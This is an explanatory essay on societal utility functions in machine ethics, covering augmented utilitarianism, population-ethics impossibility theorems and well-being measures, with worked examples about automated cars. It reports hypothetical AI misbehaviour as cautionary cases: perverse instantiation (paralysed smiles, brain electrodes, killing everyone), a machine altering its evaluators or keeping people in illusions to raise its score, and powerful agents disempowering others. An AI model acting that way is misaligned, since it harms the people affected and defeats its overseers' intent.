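# Where the societal utility function in machine ethics comes from and what it presupposes

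## What a societal utility function is and who proposed it

A societal utility function scores each option a machine could choose by how desirable society judges it to be, and the machine takes the option with the highest score. The idea belongs to machine ethics, the study of how machines ought to act when their actions affect people. The most developed version of the idea is augmented utilitarianism. Aliman and Kester (2019) proposed it in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* with very capable future systems, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), in mind. Most practical work since then has been on automated vehicles.

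Suppose a cyclist falls in front of an automated car in a town. The car can brake hard and stay in its lane, or it can mount the pavement. In the UK, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes driving on a footpath an offence, with an exception for saving life and similar emergencies, and a human driver decides on the spot whether the exception applies. The Law Commission of England and Wales asked the public and the industry whether automated vehicles should have the same latitude. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) reports that most respondents would allow the manoeuvre as a last resort to avoid a collision, while a minority would never allow it. Some respondents suggested that the car should compare the probability and severity of a collision on the road with the likelihood of harm on the pavement.

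To follow that procedure, the car needs a list of options, a probability for each result of each option, and a number for how good or bad each result is. Sensors and crash statistics can help with the options and probabilities, but they cannot measure how much worse a broken spine is than a broken wrist.

### Utility and expected utility

The number attached to a result is its utility. The expected utility of an action is the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability and summed:

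EU(a) = Σ p(r | a) × u(r)

where a is the action, r runs over the results, p(r | a) is the probability of a result given the action, and u(r) is its utility. Here is the car's choice with invented figures.

| Result | Utility | Probability if the car brakes | Probability if it mounts the pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hurt | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Someone slightly hurt | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
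| Someone badly hurt | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Braking scores 0.50 + 0.27 + 0 = 0.77. Mounting the pavement scores 0.80 + 0.048 + 0 = 0.848, so the car mounts the pavement. If someone judges a slight injury to be less bad and raises its utility from 0.6 to 0.9, while everything else stays the same, braking scores 0.905 and mounting the pavement scores 0.872, so the car brakes. The choice switches at a utility of about 0.81.

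Giving a slight injury a utility of 0.6 usually means that a certain slight injury is as bad as a gamble with a 60% chance that nobody is hurt and a 40% chance that somebody is hurt badly. Anyone who thinks the gamble is worse would choose a higher number. The distances between utilities therefore matter as well as their order, and a utility function with this property is called cardinal.

### Two meanings of "utility"

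Economists mostly use "utility" for a record of preferences. In *Aligned with Whom?*, a paper on whose goals an AI system should serve, Korinek and Balwit (2022) describe a utility function as one way to express what a person or organisation wants. It ranks possibilities by assigning numbers to them. They add that some preferences can't be expressed this way. If one consideration always outranks another, whatever the amounts, there may be no utility function that represents the ranking. For choices under risk, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that preferences can be represented by expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms.

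Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, used "utility" differently. Under his principle of utility, we approve or disapprove of an action according to its tendency to increase or diminish happiness. Utility in this sense is a good that there can be more or less of, and more is morally better.

A function can be a utility function in one sense but not the other. A burglar with orderly preferences has a utility function in the economist's sense, but that does not make the burglary good. Likewise, a careful enough survey of citizens in a society that kept slaves could have accurately represented that society's preferences. Even if a function represents what society prefers, concluding that a machine ought to act on it requires a further claim, for example that a society has the authority to decide how machines behave on its roads. Such a claim is a normative premise, because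 it concerns what is good, right or authoritative, and it does not follow from facts about people's judgements alone.

Philosophers distinguish between descriptive, normative and metaethical claims. "Most respondents would let the car mount the pavement as a last resort" is descriptive, and a survey can show it to be false. "The car should mount the pavement" is normative. "There is no fact about what the car should do apart from what people think" is metaethical because it concerns what moral claims are and what could make them true. It doesn't settle what the car should do. These distinctions matter because the literature on augmented utilitarianism relies on them. Aliman and Kester call the framework non-normative, which is open to challenge, and Reed and colleagues also call it descriptive and meta-ethical.

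### From Good to Aliman and Kester

The British statistician I. J. Good published an early paper in this line, *Ethical machines*, in the 1980s. He is better known for arguing in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still cleverer machines. He was also a lifelong advocate of expected utility as the standard of rational choice.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book he first released in 2014, gave the idea a full mathematical treatment. He started with an example of how rules can fail. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm, so a robot police officer watching a hitman take aim may break the law whatever it does. Hibbard proposed scoring the outcomes instead. The hitman and the victim can each end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine combinations, and he gave these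 values from 0 (both dead) to 1 (neither shot). With his probabilities, shooting at the hitman has an expected value of 0.764 and holding fire has 0.36, so the robot shoots.

Moving the victim from dead to unhurt adds 0.8 to the score, and doing the same for the hitman adds 0.2, so the victim counts for four times as much. If the two men counted equally and Hibbard's probabilities stayed the same, shooting would score about 0.55 and holding fire about 0.60, so the robot would not shoot. The ratio is a moral judgement that somebody has to make, though many people will think four to one is about right or too low. Hibbard presented his numbers as only one way to fill in the table. For a real system, he wanted the machine to learn human values statistically, because he thought people could not adequately write them down as rules, and to combine the preferences of all humans. He conceded that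 the design was "collectivist and intrusive" and conflicted with his own somewhat libertarian instincts.

Hibbard's main defence of utilitarian ethics for machines was that a utility function can express any ethical system that ranks possible histories completely and consistently. It can express even a morality of rules, by giving a history less utility the more rules the machine breaks in it and the more serious those rules are. This is a good argument for using a utility function, but it doesn't show which function to choose or whose ranking the machine should have. Hibbard also argued, more practically, that societies already compare supposedly incomparable things when they divide money between schools and hospitals, and that people who withhold their preferences from powerful machines leave the choice to "some non-human process".

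Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018) introduced the phrase "goal function" to this line of work in *Telling autonomous systems what to do*. They asked how people could control machines when there are too many combinations of situation and action to write a procedure for every failure and surprise. They concluded that humans must take on a new role and give machines goal functions, which contain rules, norms, constraints and moral values and specify the utility of every possible outcome of the machine's actions. People would therefore state their values themselves, whereas Hibbard proposed that the machine work them out from data.

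Aliman and Kester built on this in 2019. Their paper *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* defines ethical goal functions as explicit, cardinal utility functions that society, or some representation of it, crafts with the help of science and technology. A companion article from the same year, *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations*, states that humans must specify their ethical conceptions quantitatively for AI to be governed effectively.

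Augmented utilitarianism is Aliman and Kester's account of how to write societal utility functions safely. They developed it in response to the danger of perverse instantiation, where a machine achieves a goal as literally stated but in a way nobody wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a machine with the goal of making people smile that paralyses their faces into permanent grins. They replace "happiness" in Bentham's principle with a scientific measure of one or more final goals, meaning whatever the function is ultimately meant to promote. Society chooses the goals, and Aliman and Kester suggest well-being as a reasonable candidate.

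Aliman and Kester write that augmented utilitarianism helps to identify what the current society should want an agent, whether machine or human, to do *if* that society wants to maximise expected utility. The utility is measured against the goals that society has set itself.

Reed and colleagues, including Kester, applied the proposal to road traffic in 2021. They want legislators to set the function after public consultation, because otherwise each manufacturer will decide for itself what its cars do in hard cases. The consultancy Reed Mobility (2024) describes ethical goal functions as a mathematical description of what society expects of a vehicle's behaviour. The stated aim has also become more specific. The 2019 papers left the final goal for society to fill in, whereas Gros (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, presents augmented utilitarianism as aiming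 to minimise harm.

For six years, nobody in this line of work had a function whose numbers came from the public. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) supplied one in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, using surveys in which people choose between described options. Chloe Gros's doctoral thesis, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (2026), sets that function within a wider design for vehicles that combine learned perception with explicit rules and goals. She says the result demonstrates that such a function could feasibly be built into a vehicle that decides in real time. This is a claim about engineering, and it could be true even if the function were based on the wrong people's judgements.

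### A neighbouring idea from economics

Korinek and Balwit reached a similar idea from welfare economics, the study of how to judge whether one state of society is better than another. They distinguish two kinds of alignment that writers on AI often conflate. *Direct alignment* means that a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effects on anyone else. *Social alignment* means that its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

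Their example is a man named Mark, who builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network and finds that it makes them more politically polarised. In one version, he is dismayed. Direct alignment has failed because the system has damaged something he cares about. In the other version, he sees the polarisation and carries on. The system is doing what he wants but harming other people, which economists call an externality. The software can be identical in both versions. A car that protected its passengers by steering risk towards pedestrians would fit the second version if its maker cared only about protecting passengers.

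Korinek and Balwit represent what society wants with a social welfare function, which scores each available choice by how desirable it is for society. There are many such functions, and they can rank the same choices differently. Suppose one policy leaves three people with utilities of 9, 9 and 2, and another leaves them with 6, 6 and 6. A utilitarian function adds up the utilities, so it ranks the first policy higher, 20 to 18. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the worst-off person's utility, so it ranks the second higher, 6 to 2.

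An ethical goal function closely resembles a social welfare function, since both turn the views or interests of many people into one score per option. They differ when people disagree. Korinek and Balwit regard a complete social ranking as an ideal that is unattainable in practice. They call a system socially aligned if it respects the comparisons on which society broadly agrees, and they accept that social preferences will sometimes give no instruction. In some of those cases, they think, society may be content to let the operator choose. Reed and colleagues allow manufacturers that freedom over matters such as comfort or a sporty ride, within the limits of the function, but they do not want it extended to safety in hard cases. An ethical goal function has to score both braking and mounting the pavement even if the public is evenly divided, because the car will do one or the other. The resulting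 ranking is complete, but it is sometimes presented as society's own when much of society rejects it.

### What any such proposal has to settle

Aliman and Kester ask for agreement on which considerations a societal utility function may include, how to combine people's judgements, and how to tell afterwards whether the function worked. They do not expect people to agree on their preferences or on how much weight each consideration deserves. Whoever builds the function still has to make six choices.

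1. **What the function ranks.** It could score only the result, such as a cyclist with a broken leg, or the whole event, including what the car did to bring it about.
2. **The final goal.** Fewer injuries, greater well-being and public satisfaction with automated vehicles are different targets, and a car could do well on one and badly on another.
3. **The judges.** Aliman and Kester would ideally ask all of society, but they allow a representative panel of experts to stand in for it. Pedestrians, passengers and people who never use the road in question could each claim a say.
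4. **The aggregation rule.** Adding up everyone's scores and protecting whoever fares worst can lead to opposite choices, as in the example of the three people.
5. **The data.** People can answer survey questions, react to simulated events or reveal something by how they already drive, and these sources need not agree.
6. **The revision procedure.** Aliman and Kester compare updating the function to holding elections at regular intervals. Somebody still has to fix the interval and decide what counts as failure, and they want that yardstick agreed before anyone combines the judgements.

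## What the function ranks: outcomes, or whole events as people see them

An automated car brakes hard to avoid a cyclist, skids, and breaks his leg. Another car squeezes past the same cyclist to save its passenger two minutes, clips him, and breaks the same leg. A function that scores only the results gives both events the same number, though most people would rate them differently.

Classical utilitarianism ranks outcomes with a function U(s′), where s′ is the state of the world after the action. Aliman and Kester instead use U_x(s, a, s′), which scores the whole transition from the starting state s, through the action a, to the resulting state s′, as judged by a perceiver x. The score can therefore depend on how a result came about and on who is judging it. Engineers who train machines with rewards already use both formats, R(s′) and R(s, a, s′), depending on the task. Aliman and Kester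 argue that designers of ethical functions for critical applications do not have this choice, because U(s′) may be unsafe.

Ranking transitions instead of results changes less than it seems to, because a description of the world can include its past. If s′ contains "a cyclist whose leg a car broke to save two minutes", U(s′) can also give the two events different values. Almost any moral view can be rewritten as a utility function over histories, as Hibbard argued for rules. A ban on driving on the pavement becomes a deduction of, say, 5 from every history in which the car drives there. A believer in virtue could add points for histories in which people act bravely.

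The rewriting works less well for rules that are supposed to hold whatever the consequences. If the penalty for breaking a rule is finite, a large enough harm from following the rule will outweigh it. If the penalty is infinite, every action with any chance of breaking the rule has an expected utility of minus infinity. A car in traffic can rarely reduce that chance to zero, so the function can no longer rank its options.

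With that reservation, the format excludes very little. A function of the form U(s, a, s′) could give its highest score to running down cyclists. Aliman and Kester deny that they are trying to "consequentialise" other moral theories, or recast them as forms of consequentialism. They do say that their framework can accommodate what each theory puts first: the agent in virtue ethics, the action in duty-based ethics, and the outcome in consequentialism. The perceiver still has to assign the scores.

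### Where the perceiver's number comes from

Aliman and Kester describe the perceiver's part in their equation 1. If T stands for the transition and M for the mental state that it produces in x, the equation amounts to two steps:

M = m_x(T, B_x, P_x, E_x)

U_x(T) = v_x(M)

Perceiver x considers a transition, perhaps by watching a film of a car mounting the pavement. B_x is the stream of signals from x's body. People are only coarsely aware of these signals, as a feeling that is pleasant or unpleasant and worked up or calm, which psychologists call core affect. P_x is x's past experience, and E_x is what x senses of the surroundings. The function m_x turns the transition and these three inputs into a mental state, and v_x turns the mental state into a number on a cardinal scale. Aliman and Kester describe v_x as a scientifically determined transformation that x chooses, but they don't specify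 it further. They use the term mental-state-dependency for the claim that utility has to be computed from the mental state m_x produces.

Suppose a car knocked x down on a pavement when x was a child. The film frightens x more than a neighbour, so x scores the event at 0.2 and the neighbour scores it at 0.6. Neither is mistaken, because each score measures how the event affects that person's state of mind, and the equation has no independent standard for correcting the scores.

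Aliman and Kester present the equation as a naive simplification. They hold B_x, P_x and E_x constant while x assigns scores, although all three change over time. A stricter version would add time as another input, but they rely on the regular updates instead. They also accept that asking people to score every transition would not scale, so their practical formula uses weighted, measurable parameters.

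The equation lists what influences a person's judgement, including some things that few people would want to affect a car's decisions. Since B_x covers the body, x's hunger can change the score. *Moral programming*, a book chapter by Aliman and Kester (2022) that restates the framework, mentions two further effects. People consider a crash more severe when the car was driving itself than when a human was driving, whatever caused it. Their moral judgements can also shift when they read about an event in a second language. A faithful model of x would reproduce both effects. Someone might want to keep the first, because people are entitled to expect more of machines, and remove the second, but that requires a view about which influences are distortions. Equation 1 does not separate good influences from bad, although Aliman and Kester do want to remove some distortions, particularly people's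 mistakes in predicting their own feelings.

### The psychology behind the equation

The three inputs come from the theory of constructed emotion, associated with the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. On this theory, the brain's main task is to keep the body functioning by anticipating its needs. The brain builds every mental state, including moral judgements, from bodily signals, the surroundings and past experience. The theory rejects the idea of a separate moral faculty and of a contest between reason and emotion. It holds that every judgement involves some affect, even one that feels purely rational.

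The case for scoring whole transitions rests more on dyadic morality, a theory by the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray. They propose that people condemn an act to the extent that they see an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable patient (whoever is on the receiving end). In their account, moral condemnation involves a broken norm, negative feeling and perceived harm. In one of their studies, the time people took to call an act immoral predicted the time they took to call it harmful. They propose that everyone shares this template, but that culture affects whom people see as an agent or a victim. Discussion can also polarise people's perceptions of harm over time.

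If this theory is roughly right, a function that includes only the broken leg leaves out most of what people respond to. Errors in the theory's details might not weaken the argument much. By 2022, Aliman and Kester were also citing research suggesting that moral judgements combine intuitions about agents, deeds and consequences, as well as a view that harm is only one of many possible ingredients. They settled on four elements that a function must be able to include: perceiver, agent, action and patient.

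Aliman and Kester connect psychology to machines with a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control systems: "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They imagine an attacker who knows what people find appalling and searches for an appalling event that the function scores as acceptable. The search is easier when the function omits more of what people respond to. This is a good reason to give the function richer inputs if the machine is supposed to agree with people's moral reactions. The claim that it should agree with them is a normative premise that brain scans cannot establish.

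### Killing everyone so that everyone flourishes

The richer function is also meant to prevent perverse instantiation, the danger in Bostrom's example of the paralysed smiles. Aliman and Kester collect further examples. A machine with the goal of making people happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Another, with the goal of making *all* people happy, kills everyone so that no unhappy people remain.

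Replacing "happy" with a measure of well-being that included relationships and achievement would give the people with electrodes a poor score, but it would not fix the second example. If the goal is to make all people flourish, killing all people still achieves it, because in logic any statement about all members of an empty group is true. Aliman and Kester add a slower variant, in which the machine carries out a secret genocide until the few uninformed people left in later generations all flourish.

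They identify a "perspectival fallacy of utility assignment". The people writing the function score outcomes as remote observers, counting only how things go for whoever is alive at the end. When they return to their own point of view, they call the highest-scoring plan perverse. Their horror at the plan reflects what they value, but they left it out of the function. If they had scored the whole transition, including the killings, and counted their present reactions, the plan would have ranked last.

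This repair works, but a simpler one also works for the first plan, killing everyone. A function that adds up everybody's well-being gives an empty world a score of 0, which is lower than the score of any world full of lives worth living. Killing everyone therefore scores badly, even though the function depends only on results and not on how anyone perceives them. The problem came from the word "all", so it looks like a badly specified goal rather than a missing mental state. The secret genocide likewise scores well if the function averages well-being, because the average rises when the worst-off disappear, but it scores badly if the function adds up well-being, unless the survivors are extremely well off.

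The example of the electrodes supports the diagnosis better. Everybody may be content after the operation, and the only people who object are those who haven't had it yet. Hibbard proposed a similar safeguard, in which the utility function evaluates the outcome at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time. This prevents a machine from raising its score by altering the people who do the scoring.

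Both safeguards depend on present people having considered the plan or something close to it. Aliman and Kester concede that nobody can elicit utilities for all possible futures. A plan that no one imagined will get whatever utility the approximation happens to produce.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

Adding up well-being has its own well-known drawback. Aliman and Kester compare a population A of about 10 billion people with very high welfare and a population Z of about 10,000 billion people whose lives are barely acceptable. Suppose everyone in A has a welfare of 100 and everyone in Z has 0.2, on a scale where 0 separates lives worth living from those that are not.

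- A: 10 billion × 100 = 1,000 billion
- Z: 10,000 billion × 0.2 = 2,000 billion

Total utilitarianism ranks Z above A, with twice the score. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

Averaging avoids this result, since A averages 100 and Z averages 0.2. But it also ranks adding a hundred million people in torment to A above adding a billion people with good lives. The first group, at a welfare of −50, lowers the average to about 98.5, while the second, at 50, lowers it to about 95.5.

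Arrhenius (2000) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* that the trouble extends beyond these two formulas. An axiology is a ranking by goodness, and a welfarist one depends only on how many people have each level of welfare. His theorem assumes three conditions that seem reasonable. First, if two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the better-off population is better. Second, if it is bad to add a group of people, it is at least as bad to add a larger group who are even worse off. Third, enough excellent lives can make up for one person's welfare falling from just above zero to just below it.

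Any welfarist ranking that meets all three conditions implies at least one of three unwelcome conclusions. The first is the Repugnant Conclusion. The second, the Sadistic Conclusion, is that adding a few people in torment can be better than adding a larger number with lives worth living, as in the averaging example. The third is that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with less total welfare.

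A shorter theorem, also by Arrhenius, shows how such a proof works. It needs two intermediate populations.

| Population | Who is in it | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 billion |
| A+ | 10 billion at 101 and 9,990 billion at 0.05 | 1,509.5 billion |
| B | 10,000 billion at 0.19 | 1,900 billion |
| Z | 10,000 billion at 0.2 | 2,000 billion |

1. **A to A+.** Everyone in A gains a little, and many people with lives just worth living join them. The *Dominance Addition* condition is that this does not make things worse.
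2. **A+ to B.** Everyone moves to the same level, slightly above where the worst-off were. The *Inequality Aversion* condition is that this is at least as good, provided that enough people were badly off. Suppose that 9,990 billion is enough.
3. **B to Z.** The populations are equal in size and everyone gains, so Z is better by the *Egalitarian Dominance* condition.

It follows that Z is better than A. But under the *Quality* condition, some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population of barely positive lives. If A is that population, A is at least as good as Z. The ranking is then circular, so at least one condition must be rejected.

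Not everyone finds this alarming. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, although *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) contains a theorem that does not depend on ruling it out. Simon Knutsson rejects a condition that most of the theorems need, because he does not accept that one person's happiness can counterbalance another's suffering.

### Eckersley's case against a single function

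In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) concluded that machines making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have utility functions in the strict sense. He was thinking mainly of systems that allocate doctors' time, assess the risk posed by defendants, or fire weapons. He thought self-driving cars would so rarely have to choose between disasters that such dilemmas already get too much attention.

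A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so it must give up at least one of the conditions. Philosophers disagree about which, and there is no political consensus either, so Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a machine. Mixing the formulas doesn't help. A weighted sum of total and average welfare might look sensible for today's population, but if the population grew enough, the average would stop making any practical difference. Having the machine learn its function from people doesn't help either, because their choices across a series of paired outcomes will show the same conflict.

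He offers two alternatives. One is a partial ordering, in which the machine can find that two outcomes are not comparable. At least two comparisons must be left open to break the circle, because if only A and Z are left open, the other three comparisons together imply that Z is better than A. In the doctoral thesis *Topics in Population Ethics*, Thomas (2016) also identifies vagueness in the ranking as a promising way to escape or soften the theorems.

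In an uncertain ordering, the machine gives each comparison a probability, such as 70% that A is better. Every consistent ranking still breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 1, and at least one condition must have a 25% or greater chance of being broken. Eckersley proves the general result that, for a circle with n steps, this chance is at least 1/n. A machine with an uncertain ordering could act when one option is ahead by a set margin and otherwise ask a person.

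Uncertain objectives may not settle which action a machine should take. For such cases, Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking for supervision and choosing at random, among other strategies, and admits that none is ideal. A car with half a second to act, for example, has no time to ask for supervision. He also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will tolerate others unless they pose a broad threat. He has no proof of this, but if it were true, it would be a much stronger reason for giving machines uncertain objectives than anything in population ethics.

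### Does judging whole events escape the theorem?

In *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations*, Aliman and Kester accept that the impossibility theorems are sound but deny that they count against the feasibility of ethical goal functions. Their paper on augmented utilitarianism explains why. Most people today are repelled by Z, and a function that includes their state of mind will include that repulsion. People who already lived in a population like Z, which the paper calls Z₀, might be repelled by the move to A, since it could involve a mass dying-out or even a genocide. Whether A is better than Z would then depend on who is judging and which population they start from.

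The claim is literally correct, because Arrhenius's theorem is about rankings of populations by welfare and U_x(s, a, s′) ranks something else. But changing what is ranked may only make the original conditions inapplicable, and similar conditions for the new objects may conflict just as badly. This happens with risk: as *Population Ethics under Risk* points out, the traditional conditions don't cover gambles between populations, yet new impossibility results appear for those gambles. Aliman and Kester themselves remark in a footnote that the theorem also applies to non-consequentialist frameworks such as duty-based ethics. Looking beyond outcomes therefore can't be enough to avoid the theorem, and any escape has to come from mental-state-dependency.

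To test whether it does, we can hold the perceiver and the starting state fixed. Suppose four policies lead from today's world to A, A+, B and Z and are otherwise alike, with no killing or coercion. Aliman and Kester already hold the perceiver's body, memories and surroundings constant during scoring, so each policy gets one number from each perceiver. Here are invented scores for two perceivers.

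| Policy leads to | Perceiver x | Perceiver y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A+ | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Z | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Both prefer A to Z, so neither is committed to the Repugnant Conclusion here. Perceiver x gives up Dominance Addition by scoring A+ below A, although everyone in A gains and all the newcomers have lives worth living. Perceiver y welcomes the newcomers but dislikes the levelling, and so gives up Inequality Aversion, assuming that no larger number of badly-off people would change y's mind. Someone else might give up Quality. Nobody can keep all four conditions across the full range of populations, because together they would require a circular ranking, which numerical scores can't represent.

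The different reactions that the policies produce in x do not make the policies relevantly different, even if reactions are something over and above welfare. With everything else about x held fixed, the reaction is what generates x's ranking. If it also counted as a relevant difference between the options, it would exempt any ranking from any condition.

So this is a respectable concession. The theorem does not rule out a machine having a utility function, and Aliman and Kester are right that an ethical goal function is feasible. They are wrong if they mean that such a function can respect every intuition behind the conditions. In a narrow domain it may really escape the theorem, since no manoeuvre by a car leads to Z, but a plain U(s′) restricted to the same manoeuvres escapes in the same way.

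Aliman and Kester's best reply is probably that the conditions have no authority apart from people's intuitions. If x has vividly imagined A+ and still finds it worse than A, then x does not accept Dominance Addition, and a model of x's morality should leave it out. Their 2022 chapter lends some support to this reply by describing the framework as an empty scaffold that users fill in with functions covering a stretch of time rather than a snapshot. On that reading, they never set out to solve population ethics and have left the problem to the perceivers.

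This reply works well against a philosopher who treats the conditions as axioms, but less well against Eckersley, who finds the conflict in people themselves. Asked about one pair at a time, x might well prefer A+ to A, B to A+, Z to B, and A to Z. If x instead gives each event a number separately, this cycle doesn't appear in the numbers, but x's preferences still conflict.

Aliman and Kester count Eckersley's uncertain functions as a second way to avoid the theorems, but they object to letting a deployed machine resolve the uncertainty. People facing a hard choice can come up with an option that nobody had listed, and Aliman and Kester thought in 2022 that AI systems could not do this. They would accept an uncertain function that made the machine turn to a human, and in high-stakes cases they want any random choice left to people. Their position is quite close to Eckersley's own rule of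 asking for supervision.

### Present judges and future people

Equation 1 can direct a machine only if two normative premises are added. The first is that the reactions of present judges should govern what the machine does. The example of Z₀ shows why this premise needs a defence. If people there and people here rank A and Z in opposite orders, and each ranking is correct for its own perceivers, psychology can't determine which ranking a machine should follow when its actions affect both groups. Aliman and Kester choose the current society's ranking. There may be good democratic reasons for that choice, but those are moral reasons.

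The second premise is that people not yet born count only through the people who are alive now. Under total utilitarianism, the welfare of a child born in 2150 adds to the sum whether or not anyone today cares about her. Under U_x, she counts only through how the thought of her affects x's state of mind. If today's perceivers feel little about the distant future, the function will give almost the same score to a policy that ruins her life and one that doesn't, even if all the measurements and arithmetic are correct. Eckersley raised a similar worry that machines that learn by pooling the preferences of existing agents could end up implementing a "dictatorship of the present". Showing perceivers more vivid simulations of 2150 might make them care more, but the child would still count only through their feelings about her. Whether she should count in her own right is a separate question about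 whose judgements and interests belong in the function.

Regular updates do not remove this dependence, because each update uses scores from the people alive at the time. A society at A might approve the move to A+, its successors the move to B, and their successors the move to Z, even though the first generation would have been horrified by Z.

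## What counts as good: well-being, feelings and predictions of them

Before anyone can score a manoeuvre, society has to decide what the scores should promote. Aliman and Kester suggest well-being, which the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals already reflect.

In augmented utilitarianism, psychologists choose how to measure the goal that citizens have chosen. Their instruments for measuring well-being differ in what they include, so by choosing one, psychologists also settle part of the question that citizens were supposed to answer.

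### Measures of well-being and theories of it

Aliman and Kester discuss these candidates, among others:

- Subjective well-being combines frequent pleasant feelings, infrequent unpleasant feelings and satisfaction with one's life.
- PERMA, a measure associated with the psychologist Martin Seligman, has five parts: positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement.
- Objective happiness, a concept from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, depends on how pleasant or unpleasant each moment is. It counts as objective because a fixed rule combines the moments, so nobody has to give an overall verdict on their own life.

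Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want. Objective list theorists think some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

Objective happiness is a hedonistic measure. PERMA resembles an objective list, with pleasure as one of five items. In subjective well-being, the two components about feelings fit hedonism, while life satisfaction is closest to desire theory, because people often judge their lives by whether they got what they wanted.

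These matches are approximate. Suppose a man's friends secretly despise him and he never finds out. A hedonist would say he has lost nothing, but a desire theorist would disagree because he wanted real friends, and so would anyone whose list of goods includes friendship. Yet he would score well on all three measures, since he enjoys his evenings, feels satisfied with his life and reports good relationships. Aliman and Kester acknowledge that psychological measures of well-being include self-reported elements. A machine that maximised such a measure could raise people's scores by keeping them in comfortable illusions.

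The measures can also disagree about ordinary policies. Suppose a town can subsidise either private automated cars or shared automated shuttles. Here are invented scores out of 10 for the average resident.

| Part of PERMA | Private cars | Shared shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | 8 | 6 |
| Engagement | 6 | 6 |
| Relationships | 4 | 8 |
| Meaning | 5 | 6 |
| Achievement | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 5.6 | 6.4 |

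The cars score higher on a measure of pleasure alone, which uses only the first row, while the shuttles score higher on PERMA with equal weights. If positive emotions counted for more than about 43% of the total and the other four parts shared the rest equally, the cars would score higher on PERMA too. Psychologists can find out whether the five scores tend to rise together and whether people give the same answers a month later, but the town council can't learn from either finding how much friendship makes up for a loss of pleasure.

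Aliman and Kester have another reason for choosing well-being. They imagine a stable society in which everyone scores highly on a measure such as PERMA. People there would have more similar memories, surroundings and bodily feelings, so their moral judgements might become more alike, and one function could then fit most of them. They hope that pursuing well-being could make this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

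Aliman and Kester offer this only as a conceivable development. The philosophers who disagree about population ethics mostly have enough food and friends already, which is some reason to doubt it. Convergence also doesn't show that a goal is good. Forced lobotomies, which they list among perverse ways to make people happy, would presumably reduce moral disagreement too.

Aliman and Kester consider it unfeasible to work out how each event affects people's well-being, so they have each perceiver state preferences about whatever he or she considers relevant to well-being in a particular domain, such as road traffic. The numbers in the function therefore represent people's beliefs about their well-being, and these beliefs can be wrong. Well-being itself can serve as a check on the finished function.

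### Decision, predicted, experienced and instant utility

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) separated two meanings of "utility". Decision utility, which is roughly the economist's meaning, is the weight an outcome has in a decision. Experienced utility, which is roughly Bentham's, is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is for the person who lives through it. People can report experienced utility as it happens (instant utility) or when they look back on the whole episode (remembered utility). Aliman and Kester also use predicted utility, a person's belief about the experienced utility of a future outcome.

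Suppose Maria's automated car offers her the motorway or a coast road. She expects to enjoy the motorway more because it is quicker, so its predicted utility is higher. She chooses it, so its decision utility is also higher. If she turned a dial every minute to show how she felt, the readings would record her instant utility, and they might show that she was tense throughout. That evening she might remember the drive as fine because the last few miles were empty.

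Aliman and Kester's case for simulations starts from these distinctions. They think cognitive biases prevent people from reliably choosing what is best for their own well-being, so designers cannot infer utilities from people's choices, for example from large collections of behavioural data. Instant utility would be a better basis, but nobody can measure how people feel during a future event. The most basic version of augmented utilitarianism therefore relies on predicted utility. But people also predict their feelings badly, and Aliman and Kester want to use technology to reduce this problem.

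### When people choose more pain

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports a well-known experiment in which people's choices did not match their feelings. Participants went through two painful trials. In the short trial, they held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15 °C. Those last 30 seconds still hurt, but for most people they hurt distinctly less.

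The researchers later let the participants choose which trial to repeat. A significant majority chose the long one, even though it included all the pain of the short one plus another half minute of pain. *Duration Neglect*, a web page about the experiment, puts the majority at 69%.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose water at 14 °C has an instant utility of −8, and that this improves steadily to −4 during the extra half-minute. If we multiply utility by minutes, the short trial scores −8 and the long trial scores −8 − 3 = −11. But people looking back on an unpleasant episode tend to judge it mostly by its worst and final moments, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Averaging those two moments gives −8 for the short trial and −6 for the long one, so the long trial seems better in retrospect.

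A machine that learned from these choices would give people the extra pain, while one that maximised the sum of instant utility would spare them but overrule what most of them chose. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe such retrospective evaluations as systematic errors that can lead people to prefer a plainly worse option.

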